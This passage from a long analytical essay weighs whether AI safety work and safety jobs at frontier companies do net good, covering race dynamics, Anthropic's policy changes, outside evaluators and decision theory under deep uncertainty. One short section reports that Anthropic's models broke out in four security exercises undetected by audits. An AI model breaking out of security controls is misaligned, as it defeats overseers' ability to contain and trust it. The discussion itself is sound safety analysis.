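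The disagreement is also about ethics. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would value the good future at 0 at best, so they would consider any research harmful if it replaced extinction with even a slight chance of a near miss. For them, alignment research could have positive expected value only by making near misses or deliberate cruelty less likely.

The risk of harm also depends on the method of alignment. Another participant in the discussion agreed with a proposal to keep an AI's goals so far from the worst outcomes that no single error could cause them. Teaching an AI all of human values brings it closer to those outcomes, while training it to do limited tasks under supervision may not. Byrnes replied that safety research includes finding out which method to attempt, and might lead researchers to advise strongly against teaching an AI all of human values.

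He also argued that planning beats improvising in expectation, even without feedback. If one team studies the rules of a new board game for an hour while an equally skilled team watches television, he would bet on the first team. Some of its ideas may backfire, but its planning only has to be better than none. Likewise, it is better if someone has thought about sign errors in advance.

MichaelStJules answered that thinking about a problem in private may be mostly harmless, but publishing the results can change what other people do in ways that are hard to judge. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who said whenever he investigated an AI project for funding, he found it nearly as likely to be net negative as net positive. Byrnes suspected Muehlhauser's finding applied mainly to policy work. He thought most technical safety research was helpful on some plausible views and harmless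 on the rest. He also thought a project with a clear benefit should go ahead unless someone could name an equally clear and specific harm.

The board game analogy works best for research that helps almost anyone who wants to avoid a disaster, such as the study of sign errors. It works less well for a general method of making AI obey, because other groups can read the research and may have different goals.

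## How does the calculation change for safety work inside a frontier AI company?

People who consider a safety job at a frontier AI company often begin by asking whether the company is net positive. The answer doesn't settle whether to take the job, because the company will exist whether or not they join. Three expected values are involved, and each has its own counterfactual baseline:

- The value of the company is the difference between the world with it and the world without it.
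- The value of its safety programme is the difference between the company as it is and the same company with no such programme.
- The value of one more safety employee is the difference between that person accepting the job and turning it down.

### A useful job at a harmful company

Suppose a company with no safety programme would do 1,000 units of harm, by speeding up the race and releasing dangerous systems. Its safety programme prevents 600 of them. The programme is then worth +600 and the company −400. For one more safety employee,

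value of joining = (1 − r)(R − H) + D − O.

R is the good done by the research in that post, and H is the harm done by helping the company compete, for instance by making its products more reliable. The next candidate would produce a share r of both anyway. D is the good the employee does by changing the company's decisions, beyond what the next candidate would do. O is the good the employee would do in the best alternative job.

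| Case | r | R | H | D | O | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Next candidate would influence decisions just as much | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Post would stay empty | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Work mostly helps the company compete | 0.75 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Better job available elsewhere | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

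The company's −400 isn't part of this sum and matters only indirectly, since a company that ignores its safety staff will leave them with a small D. Even a job at a net positive company does harm if it keeps someone from much better work elsewhere.

Some people excuse the harm they do at a company by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. They then have to discount the value of their research by the same share. When r is close to 1, most of what remains is D, which is the hardest term for an outsider to check. If hundreds of safety staff reason alike and would stay or leave together, they should consider the value of the whole programme instead of one post.

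### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for about seven years, joined Anthropic in November 2025. His job was to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document describing how Claude should behave. When he announced the move, he wrote that Anthropic was net positive in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would like.

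He thinks a frontier company is unusually well placed to study the most capable models and publish what it finds, set an example for the industry, support regulation, and warn the public at the right moment. He judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. But he is wary of counting on any of these actions if they would cost the company a lot of money.

In the same post, he says there is a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future. He also sees a serious chance that Anthropic will cause, or play an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment, and says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to build superintelligence.

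This is compatible with calling the company net positive. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic in the race and 21% without it, and that Anthropic's own system would cause a quarter of the catastrophes that could happen with it in the race. Anthropic then has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even though its presence lowers the total risk by 1 percentage point. Carlsmith gives no such figures. His argument requires that others would build the technology anyway, which he says is the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now.

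Carlsmith feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this thought experiment must also include what the staff would be doing instead. Leaving out either the safety researchers or the other researchers can reverse the answer. Suppose the world would be 100 units worse if the company and all its people vanished. If its safety researchers would have done 150 units of good elsewhere, the company's net effect is −50. If its other researchers would also have done 80 units of harm at less careful rivals, the net effect is +30.

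He doesn't treat the answer as decisive for his own choice. As a first approximation, he says, new employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But the particular work a person does there can outweigh that harm. He thinks some safety researchers he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative.

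Carlsmith's own post shows how uncertain R can be. He acknowledged the argument that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions achieve little. He still thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn a lot from seeing how a frontier company operates.

Carlsmith also decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being. A reader objected that people who assess a company's risks shouldn't stand to lose large sums if they find it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, but he also weighed what he could donate and his own security and freedom. Shares can therefore raise the value of a job by funding donations and lower it by reducing D, since staff who push for a costly pause also reduce their own wealth. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected his decisions, and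 another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

### What can one careful company do about the others?

Karnofsky's case rests more on what other companies do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes three ways to reduce risk that only a frontier company can use. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract staff by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on rivals to improve. And it can use its access to powerful models to tell the world what those models can do. One practical measure he cites is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

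Whether a careful company lowers the total risk depends partly on how many rivals copy its safety measures. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, about 10 in total. One of them invents a measure that cuts a company's risk by a fifth, so its own share falls to 1.6 points and the total to 9.6. If all four rivals copy the measure, the total falls to 8. Without the careful company, the measure wouldn't exist and the four rivals would add 8 points between them, or more if its customers, investors and staff moved to them, as they might, and brought some of its risk along.

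| Share of the company's 2 points that would move to rivals | Total risk without the company | Share of rivals' risk the measure must cover to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 100% |
| Half | 9 points | 38% |
| All | 10 points | 0% |

In the last case the company lowers the total risk even if nobody copies it. Karnofsky's claim that the remaining companies would quickly take over the investment and much of the talent therefore supports his case at least as much as the three routes do. The rivals' eagerness to win is a good reason to expect them to continue, but we can't tell from it how much of Anthropic's research they could replace.

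There is some evidence of pressure on rivals, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

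Karnofsky sees no way for voluntary measures to get the risk really low without government policy, so part of a company's value is in testing rules that governments could later impose on everyone.

### The case against

The table ignores any effect on the speed of the race, which many critics raise first. thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others both to race and to follow its example on safety. He considers its safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the good example doesn't make up for the faster race. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

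Karnofsky expects only a "slight" slowdown if cautious people withdraw, but even a slight effect can do substantial harm. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of everyone else and competition from it makes its rivals 5% faster over three years. Anthropic then brings advanced AI forward by about five months. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the total increase is 0.5 points. In the middle row of the table, this raises the share of rivals' risk that the measure must cover from 38% to 69%. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much risk a lost month adds, so Karnofsky and his critics could disagree about the company even if they agreed about the slowdown.

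Critics also worry about concentrating safety talent at one company. Carlsmith lists several costs: safety-minded people there may come to think alike, they may hesitate to criticise their employer, and a single bad decision could affect them all. He accepts that he is adding to the problem. In the formula, each safety researcher who moves to the company makes the next one easier to replace there and harder to replace outside it. One more job there therefore adds less value as the programme grows, even if the programme as a whole is very valuable.

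Safety staff can also give the company credibility it hasn't earned. If their presence persuades a regulator or a customer to trust a system too much, the resulting harm belongs in H. Carlsmith says he published his criticisms of Anthropic partly so that people wouldn't mistake his joining for a full endorsement, but most employees don't publish such criticisms.

The largest disagreement may be over politics. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues in response that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

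Suppose such an agreement would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. If Anthropic's opposition to a pause lowers the chance of an agreement by 5 percentage points, it raises the risk by 0.5 points, as much as the five months of acceleration. If the company's warnings raise the chance of an agreement by the same amount, they lower the risk by 0.5 points. Anthropic has both warned about the danger and argued against a halt, and there is no good way to measure the net effect.

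### A weaker promise and a short delay

Critics have long predicted that safety commitments would give way under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

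The revision reduces the chance that Anthropic will stop when stopping matters most. Suppose stopping at that moment would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, and an analyst had given the company a 10% chance of doing it. The expected reduction in risk was 0.5 points. If the revision lowers the chance to 4%, the expected reduction falls to 0.2 points. Someone who never believed the pledge would subtract less. Carlsmith, for example, had already declined to rely on actions that would badly hurt the company's business.

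Anthropic then slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Amodei's essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the new dates as "from November to January". Amodei's reasons were better alignment and better protection against theft, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay.

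Outsiders can't check the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. But in its October stock-market filing, the company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

The delay's direct effect is small. If it set the whole frontier back by six weeks, and each month of delay reduces risk by 0.1 points, the gain is about 0.14 points. The true gain is probably lower, because Anthropic continued other research and its rivals kept training. Tech Trenches also notes that the company released new models in September and November, before and after its announcement to investors. The delay shows that Anthropic will accept some cost while others race, but it is little evidence of whether the company would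 accept a year's delay.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. If the company trains four such models a year, and each makes research 10% faster than its predecessor did, it loses 10% of 56 days, or about six days of progress a year. Lotz reports that Amodei considers the rule a small first step. The rule could matter more if each new model sped up research much more than the last one did. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and getting such a law passed would be worth far more than the company's own rule.

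### What the incidents and the evaluators add

The four break-ins by Anthropic's models during security exercises lower the estimate of how much the company's safety programme achieves, mainly because its audits had given no warning of them.

Suppose an outsider thought it equally likely that the audits catch 90% of severe faults or only 50%, which gives an expected catch rate of 70%. A miss is five times as likely if the lower figure is right, so a single miss reduces the expected rate to about 57%. Four independent misses would reduce it further, but these four all happened in exercises with the same kind of configuration error. The newer models' better behaviour in simulated reruns is weak evidence in the programme's favour.

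Outside evaluators could improve such estimates. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. The six can't access customer data or the design of the models.

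Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's August report, though Anthropic made no redactions. Other evaluators still have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators. One of Anthropic's is the consulting firm Accenture, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

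Outside evaluators are relevant to two of Karnofsky's routes. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let them in, which is one of the better recent examples of a practice spreading to a rival. But Anthropic probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny after a year of hacking incidents involving AI agents. CNA also reports that both companies had tried to keep significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

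The evaluators have also told the public things the company had not. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

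Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Better information reduces risk only if it changes what somebody does, and it isn't possible to tell whether METR's work did.

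### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important new figures on the other side of the calculation come from the same investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential data and staff interviews. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

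Benchmark scores alone gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check, so they could exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic's internal figures are more dramatic and less reliable. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

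At 1.9 times the old pace, a company would still make about 1.7 years' worth of progress in a year (1.9 × 46/52) even if the six-week delay stopped its work completely. A faster pace also makes each calendar month of delay more valuable. If a law takes two years to pass, AI companies make two years' worth of progress in the meantime at the old pace, and four at double that pace.

It is much less clear how far they change the value of the company's existence, because METR studied only Anthropic. If rivals are speeding up just as much, they would reach the same point soon after Anthropic, and its departure would still delay the frontier by only a few months. If rivals have fallen behind, Karnofsky's July 2025 claim that withdrawal would slow progress only slightly may no longer hold. Finding out would require the same measurements at several companies.

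Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but this means that a frontier company's best evidence about the danger can be evidence it shouldn't publish, which limits how much it can inform the public.

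For someone considering a safety job, automated research mainly changes r. If AI agents can do most of the research in that job, the next candidate can produce nearly all of it too. If r is 1 in the starting case, research and competitive harm both drop out, and the value of joining falls from +1.0 to D − O, or +0.5. It stays positive only if the new employee can still change what the company decides, and soon enough to matter. If progress is twice as fast, someone who needs a year to gain that influence will gain it only after two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

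## Can the sizes be estimated when even the sign is uncertain?

Expected value requires more information than the chance of doing good does, and a sceptic can fairly ask who has it. Suppose a team puts a project's conditional sign probability at 60% and thinks the possible loss is somewhere between half the possible gain and twice the gain. By the break-even formula, the project needs a 33% chance of doing good if the loss is half the gain and a 67% chance if it is twice the gain. The team's 60% falls between the two. If the gain is 100 units, the expected value is

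0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 50 = +40

with the smaller loss and

0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 200 = −20

with the larger one. The team started with one doubtful number, added another, and still can't tell whether the project is worth doing.

The team doesn't need to know the exact ratio of loss to gain if it can estimate how likely each possible ratio is. If losses of 50 and 200 are equally likely, the average loss is 125 and the expected value is 60 − 50 = +10. The expected value turns negative only if the team gives the larger loss more than a two-thirds chance.

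But the team may have no grounds for choosing any particular probability. One member might say 50% and another 80%, and neither could point to evidence that the other had overlooked. The +10 would then come from an arbitrary choice. Philosophers disagree about whether people in this position should pick a number anyway.

### A range instead of a number

An *imprecise credence* is a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend putting the chance of rain tomorrow at "0.50496847". Clifton expects most people to find this answer silly, and infers that they already accept some imprecision, so they can only argue about how much. A defender of precise numbers can answer that the extra digits are silly only because no decision depends on them.

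Some evidence supports a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, gives the example of a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, describe a harder case, in which an unfamiliar, oddly shaped object has sides marked A and B and its physical behaviour is uncertain. On the standard Bayesian view, a person should still have an exact probability that it will land on A. AI safety work is much more like this object than the coin.

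The table shows how a range of probabilities turns into a range of expected values.

| Conditional sign probability | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 1,000 | 1,000 | −100 to +100 |
| 45% to 55% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −100,000 to +100,000 |
| 45% to 55% | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | −650 to +325 |
| 55% to 65% | 1,000 | 500 to 1,200 | +10 to +475 |

Larger stakes widen the range but don't make it clearer whether the work does good on average. The whole range in the last row is positive, so an imprecise estimate can sometimes still show whether it does.

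Under the usual rule for imprecise credences, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. The project in the first row is therefore neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and the two aren't equally good either. If they were, a sure bonus of 10 units would make the project better than doing nothing, but the bonus only moves its range of expected values to −90 to +110, which still includes zero. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*. The project with the bonus is still better than the same project without it, even though their ranges overlap, because it is worth 10 units more whatever the probability is.

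Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never holds a range of probabilities, because a range can lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose one grant gains 12 units if alignment is hard and loses 10 if it is easy, and a second grant does the reverse. Together they gain 2 units for certain. A funder who puts the chance that alignment is hard at 40% to 60% gets an expected value of −1.2 to +3.2 for each grant, and so may refuse the first and later the second. A funder who used any single probability would have favoured at least one of them.

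In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) responds to a related argument by saying that a choice can take earlier choices into account. A funder who remembers refusing the first grant can accept the second. This works for one funder, but not for two who each refuse one grant without consulting the other.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about the long run. In simple cluelessness, the possible good and bad effects balance. For example, someone who saves a drowning child might be saving a future tyrant, but might equally be saving someone who stops one. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and different specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. AI safety is a natural example of the second kind, since early warnings about AI both drew researchers into safety work and helped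 inspire the founding of frontier companies.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* uses a rule under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative has higher expected value under every probability assignment in a range. If long-run effects dominate and the range is wide, the rule excludes very little, so it doesn't support the usual rankings of which causes do the most good.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, goes further in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), arguing that people should sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is more likely. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he applies this to *unawareness*, which means not having thought of some of an action's possible consequences.

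DiGiovanni's argument concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He says that to prefer one action to another on those grounds, a person needs some reason to think that an idealised version of themselves would give it the higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can reason through every possibility in full detail. Real people can't, because their categories are too coarse and some futures haven't occurred to anyone. The category "misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers futures that differ enormously in value.

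Suppose that the outcomes a team can think of have a 95% chance between them and are worth +20 on average. The remaining 5% covers everything else, and the team can't rule out any average value from −1,000 to +1,000 for it. The expected value is then

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−1,000 to +1,000) = −31 to +69.

The team can get a positive answer by assuming that the unknown part is worth zero, or a negative one by assuming −500. If it has no reason to prefer either assumption, it has no reason to call the project good or bad on average. DiGiovanni thinks people are probably in this position when they compare any two actions, at least if they count all the effects. That includes comparisons with doing nothing, so the argument doesn't favour inaction. It also doesn't imply that nothing matters, because people can still act on honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on total consequences.

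### Have altruists really been so wrong?

Part of the evidence for this bleak view is historical. DiGiovanni says altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what does good, and that they will probably discover more. He took questions about this in July 2026 in an Effective Altruism Forum session, *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026).

Asked for the clearest example of a reversal, DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to make people eat less beef. Many people who care about animals probably considered these campaigns clearly good until they realised that diners might switch to smaller animals, and it takes many chickens to replace the meat of one cow.

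The questioner had read about that problem in a 2007 post and pointed out that the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology was called an "attention hazard" by 2011. On this view, people had thought of these risks but misjudged them. The questioner also had the impression that new considerations that change everything had become rare since about 2016.

DiGiovanni replied that people had been only coarsely aware of many such risks and had not seen the specific ways they might cause harm. But if so, these cases show poor estimation as much as unawareness, and better estimates might have prevented some of the mistakes. Another participant in the *AMA* thought the movement was too young to be a good source of evidence. A decade without big surprises is weak evidence about effects that could last for millions of years. Alchemists looking for eternal life discovered gunpowder, and they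 could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare.

### Ordinary decisions have the same problem

*Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) opened a competition in June 2026 for responses to the argument, with up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. One entry defends acting on a best guess, mainly by objecting that unawareness affects every decision. Someone who eats a sandwich can't list everything that might go wrong, or measure how much they have overlooked, because what they overlooked isn't in their model. If they can reasonably eat the sandwich anyway, they can reasonably act on a best guess about AI.

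In a comment under the announcement, DiGiovanni agreed that almost no real-world belief should be precise. But he said that in short-term decisions, unlike those about the far future, the best choice is usually the same whichever value in the range is correct. For a short-term decision such as whether to eat a sandwich, people can also rely on their understanding of how sandwiches work and a long record of eating them safely.

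The defender of best guesses answers that nobody has checked every reasonable way of modelling a sandwich, and that trusting the record is also a leap because nobody has eaten this sandwich before. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. It argues that people can justifiably choose in at least some contrived situations, so the most radical version of the argument must be wrong.

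However, the cases at either end still differ, even if the boundary between them is blurred. Billions of people have eaten sandwiches and seen the results, but nobody has seen how a research grant affected the next billion years. The objection is effective against the claim that no two actions are ever comparable, but it gives much less reason to trust a particular estimate of AI safety's long-run effects.

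The entry that defends best guesses also says people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. But mathematicians eventually learn whether many conjectures were true, and that feedback trains their judgement. People who judge the total effect of safety work get no such feedback.

### How far does forecasting skill reach?

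A better reply is that forecasting difficulty comes in degrees, with dice easy to predict, wars and elections harder, and the far future harder still. Political forecasters can't list every possibility or explain exactly where their numbers come from, yet they give precise probabilities and do better than chance. DiGiovanni quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who rejects imprecise credences because replacing numbers with coarser judgements "leads to worse decisions and predictions". A forecaster whose 51% predictions come true 51% of the time can profit by betting on them at even odds, but would earn nothing by treating them as undecided.

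DiGiovanni doesn't see why skill at near-term forecasting should carry over to the far future with the precision needed. He said in the *AMA* that this would remain a problem even if AI made people much better at predicting events a few years ahead. He also says that intuitions about what does good may follow something other than the truth, such as which possibilities people find interesting. He thinks it is unclear how to weigh the evidence from near-term forecasting against that concern.

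Using forecasting results from 2025 to trust forecasts about 2027 also means generalising to a new situation, as defenders of best guesses point out, but that step is much smaller than generalising from those results to the effects of AI safety work. Forecasters can also check their predictions, for example by finding out whether a war ended by a certain date. The sceptical career estimate discussed earlier implied a change in extinction risk of about one in 26 million, and no forecasting record shows that people can tell whether a change that small is up or down.

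The record therefore supports Wiblin's 60/40, which concerned the next few decades, better than it supports any figure for the next billion years. It doesn't show that the longer-term figure is meaningless, because if guesses about that horizon were right 50.1% of the time, acting on them would still have an expected value of 0.2% of an enormous stake. The dispute is over whether anyone can justify 50.1% rather than 49.9%.

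### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

If the unknown effects of an action are as likely to be good as bad, and equally large, they cancel out in expectation and the decision depends only on the known effects. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill, who takes this view of the way any action changes who gets born through tiny disturbances. Even DiGiovanni accepts that symmetry can justify a precise number. In a case from the philosopher James Joyce, an urn contains coins with one black and one grey side. For every coin with a chance *x* of landing grey, there is another with a chance of 1 − *x*. The chance of grey is therefore exactly 50%, even though the coin drawn could have any bias.

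A participant in the *AMA* asked, on behalf of the AI model Claude, why the effects nobody has thought of shouldn't be treated the same way. DiGiovanni answered that a person can have general reasons to think these effects are asymmetric without being able to name any of them. For example, people may tend to notice certain kinds of consequence and miss others, and each new discovery is evidence about what else they may have missed. A reader of *Cluelessness* thought this was good news, because anyone who knows which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the reasons point in several directions, and that not knowing how to combine them is different from having no reasons.

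The defender of best guesses illustrates cancelling with two hidden piles of heavy objects. Someone who knows nothing about the piles should assign them the same expected weight, even though they are very unlikely to weigh exactly the same. A commenter proposed a sharper test. Suppose a person has serious reasons to think the first pile is heavier and other serious reasons to think the second is, and then learns that a light wind has blown some dust from one to the other. If the dust determines which pile they should bet on, they must have been treating the serious reasons as exactly balanced.

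If someone with precise credences is at exactly 50%, the dust tips the balance, which is no more absurd than any other tie-break. If they are at 50.3%, it probably doesn't. But the test exposes a common mistake about cancelling. It is reasonable to treat effects as cancelling out when a person has no information about them either way, but not to set aside specific worries, such as faster AI development or an obedient AI in the wrong hands, because they are hard to weigh.

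Some people think the unknown effects are more likely to point the same way as the known ones. If the considerations people have found were a random sample of all considerations, and most of them favoured a project, then most of the rest probably would too. DiGiovanni denies that the sample is random. His objection weakens the inference, but to reverse it he would need a reason to think people mainly overlook considerations against the project.

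Critics also complain that the ranges in this debate tend to be suspiciously convenient. A range of 40% to 60% is the only one of its width that averages exactly 50%. A range of 42% to 62% would average 52%, which would give work with equal gains and losses a positive expected value. People who believe in imprecise credences reject this averaging because it gives every point in the range the same weight, and they think no set of weights is better justified than the others. They therefore consider the sign just as uncertain with a range of 42% to 62% as with 40% to 60%.

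The complaint about arbitrariness is more serious when applied to the ends of the range. If gains and losses were equal, a range of 51% to 71% would give a clear verdict, but a range of 49% to 71% would not. In the *AMA*, DiGiovanni said he would start as someone with precise credences does and include every probability distribution among which the choice seems arbitrary. Two careful people could do this and still put the lower end on opposite sides of 50%. A range replaces one arbitrary number with two, and when the verdict depends on them, anyone defending the range has to explain why they chose those ends.

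### The highest estimate is usually too high

People who do use precise numbers still shouldn't take their first estimates at face value. Suppose a funder estimates the value of ten projects that are all worth nothing, and each estimate has an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The highest estimate will be about +15 on average, so a funder who picks that project will expect about 15 units of value and get none. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It happens even when the individual estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest one tends to select an overestimate.

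Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a view of what such projects are usually worth before anyone has studied this one. If both the prior and the error follow bell curves, then

adjusted estimate = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

If projects of this kind have a mean value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes

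10 × 1/(1 + 100) ≈ 0.1.

The prior also lowers the estimated chance of doing good, from 84% based on the estimate of 10 alone to about 54%.

How much the estimate shrinks depends on the tails of the prior. The last column of the table uses a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. Like the bell curve, it is centred on 0 and puts half of all projects between −0.67 and +0.67.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate, bell-curve prior | Adjusted estimate, heavy-tailed prior |
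|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9.8 |

If the prior is a bell curve, a true value of 10 is almost impossible, so even a careful estimate of 10 shrinks by half. If the prior has a heavy tail, values that large do occur, so the careful estimate hardly changes, but the rough estimate still shrinks by 94%. Estimates of harm shrink in the same way, so someone who uses a heavy-tailed prior to defend a huge benefit must also use it for a huge harm.

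This matters for ambitious AI safety work because plans to shape the whole future have the largest estimates and also the largest errors. With the bell-curve prior, a modest project with an estimate of 2 and an error of 1 has an adjusted value of 1, ten times that of the ambitious project at 0.1. Uncertainty about the estimate reduces expected value, whereas the independent side effects considered earlier only widened the spread of outcomes around an average the team already knew.

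Shrinkage can't settle the dispute over imprecise credences, because the prior is itself a judgement, and the rougher the estimate, the more the answer depends on it. If the prior mean is −0.2 instead of 0, the estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes −0.1. Someone who considers every prior mean between −0.2 and +0.2 defensible would get adjusted values from about −0.1 to +0.3.

### Acting with and without a best guess

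A person who accepts precise best guesses can calculate an expected value for AI safety work, however uncertain the inputs are. They average over the possible losses and gains, include an allowance for effects they haven't thought of, and shrink the result. The defender of best guesses accepts that the answer may be unstable. On a question like whether to pause AI, a little more thought can change the estimate more than 6,000 extra signatures on an open letter would. The defender says it is still reasonable to act on the estimate one has when one stops thinking. But an estimate meant to cover all the effects has to include strange and remote ones too, even if they are awkward to model.

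Someone who rejects precise best guesses can't judge a project's total effects from a 51% or even 60% chance of net benefit, unless the answer is the same across the whole range of odds and sizes. It is the same in the last row of the first table. If that row described the effects over the next 50 years, this person could say the project has positive expected value over that period.

They could then set aside the later effects because they have no view on them. Philosophers call this *bracketing*. DiGiovanni says bracketing arguably favours causes with near-term benefits, but he doubts that there is a principled way to decide which effects to set aside. Anyone who brackets the later effects also has to leave out the 10^14 future lives that make the stakes look so large.

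## Should a chance of doing harm count for more than expected value allows?

People can accept every number in an expected value calculation and still reject the answer. Suppose a safety project has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is +2, but many people would hesitate to go ahead. They may dislike risk, or they may think causing harm is worse than failing to help. Both positions have serious defenders, and on either one the chance of doing harm matters beyond its effect on expected value.

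### Extra weight for the worse outcomes

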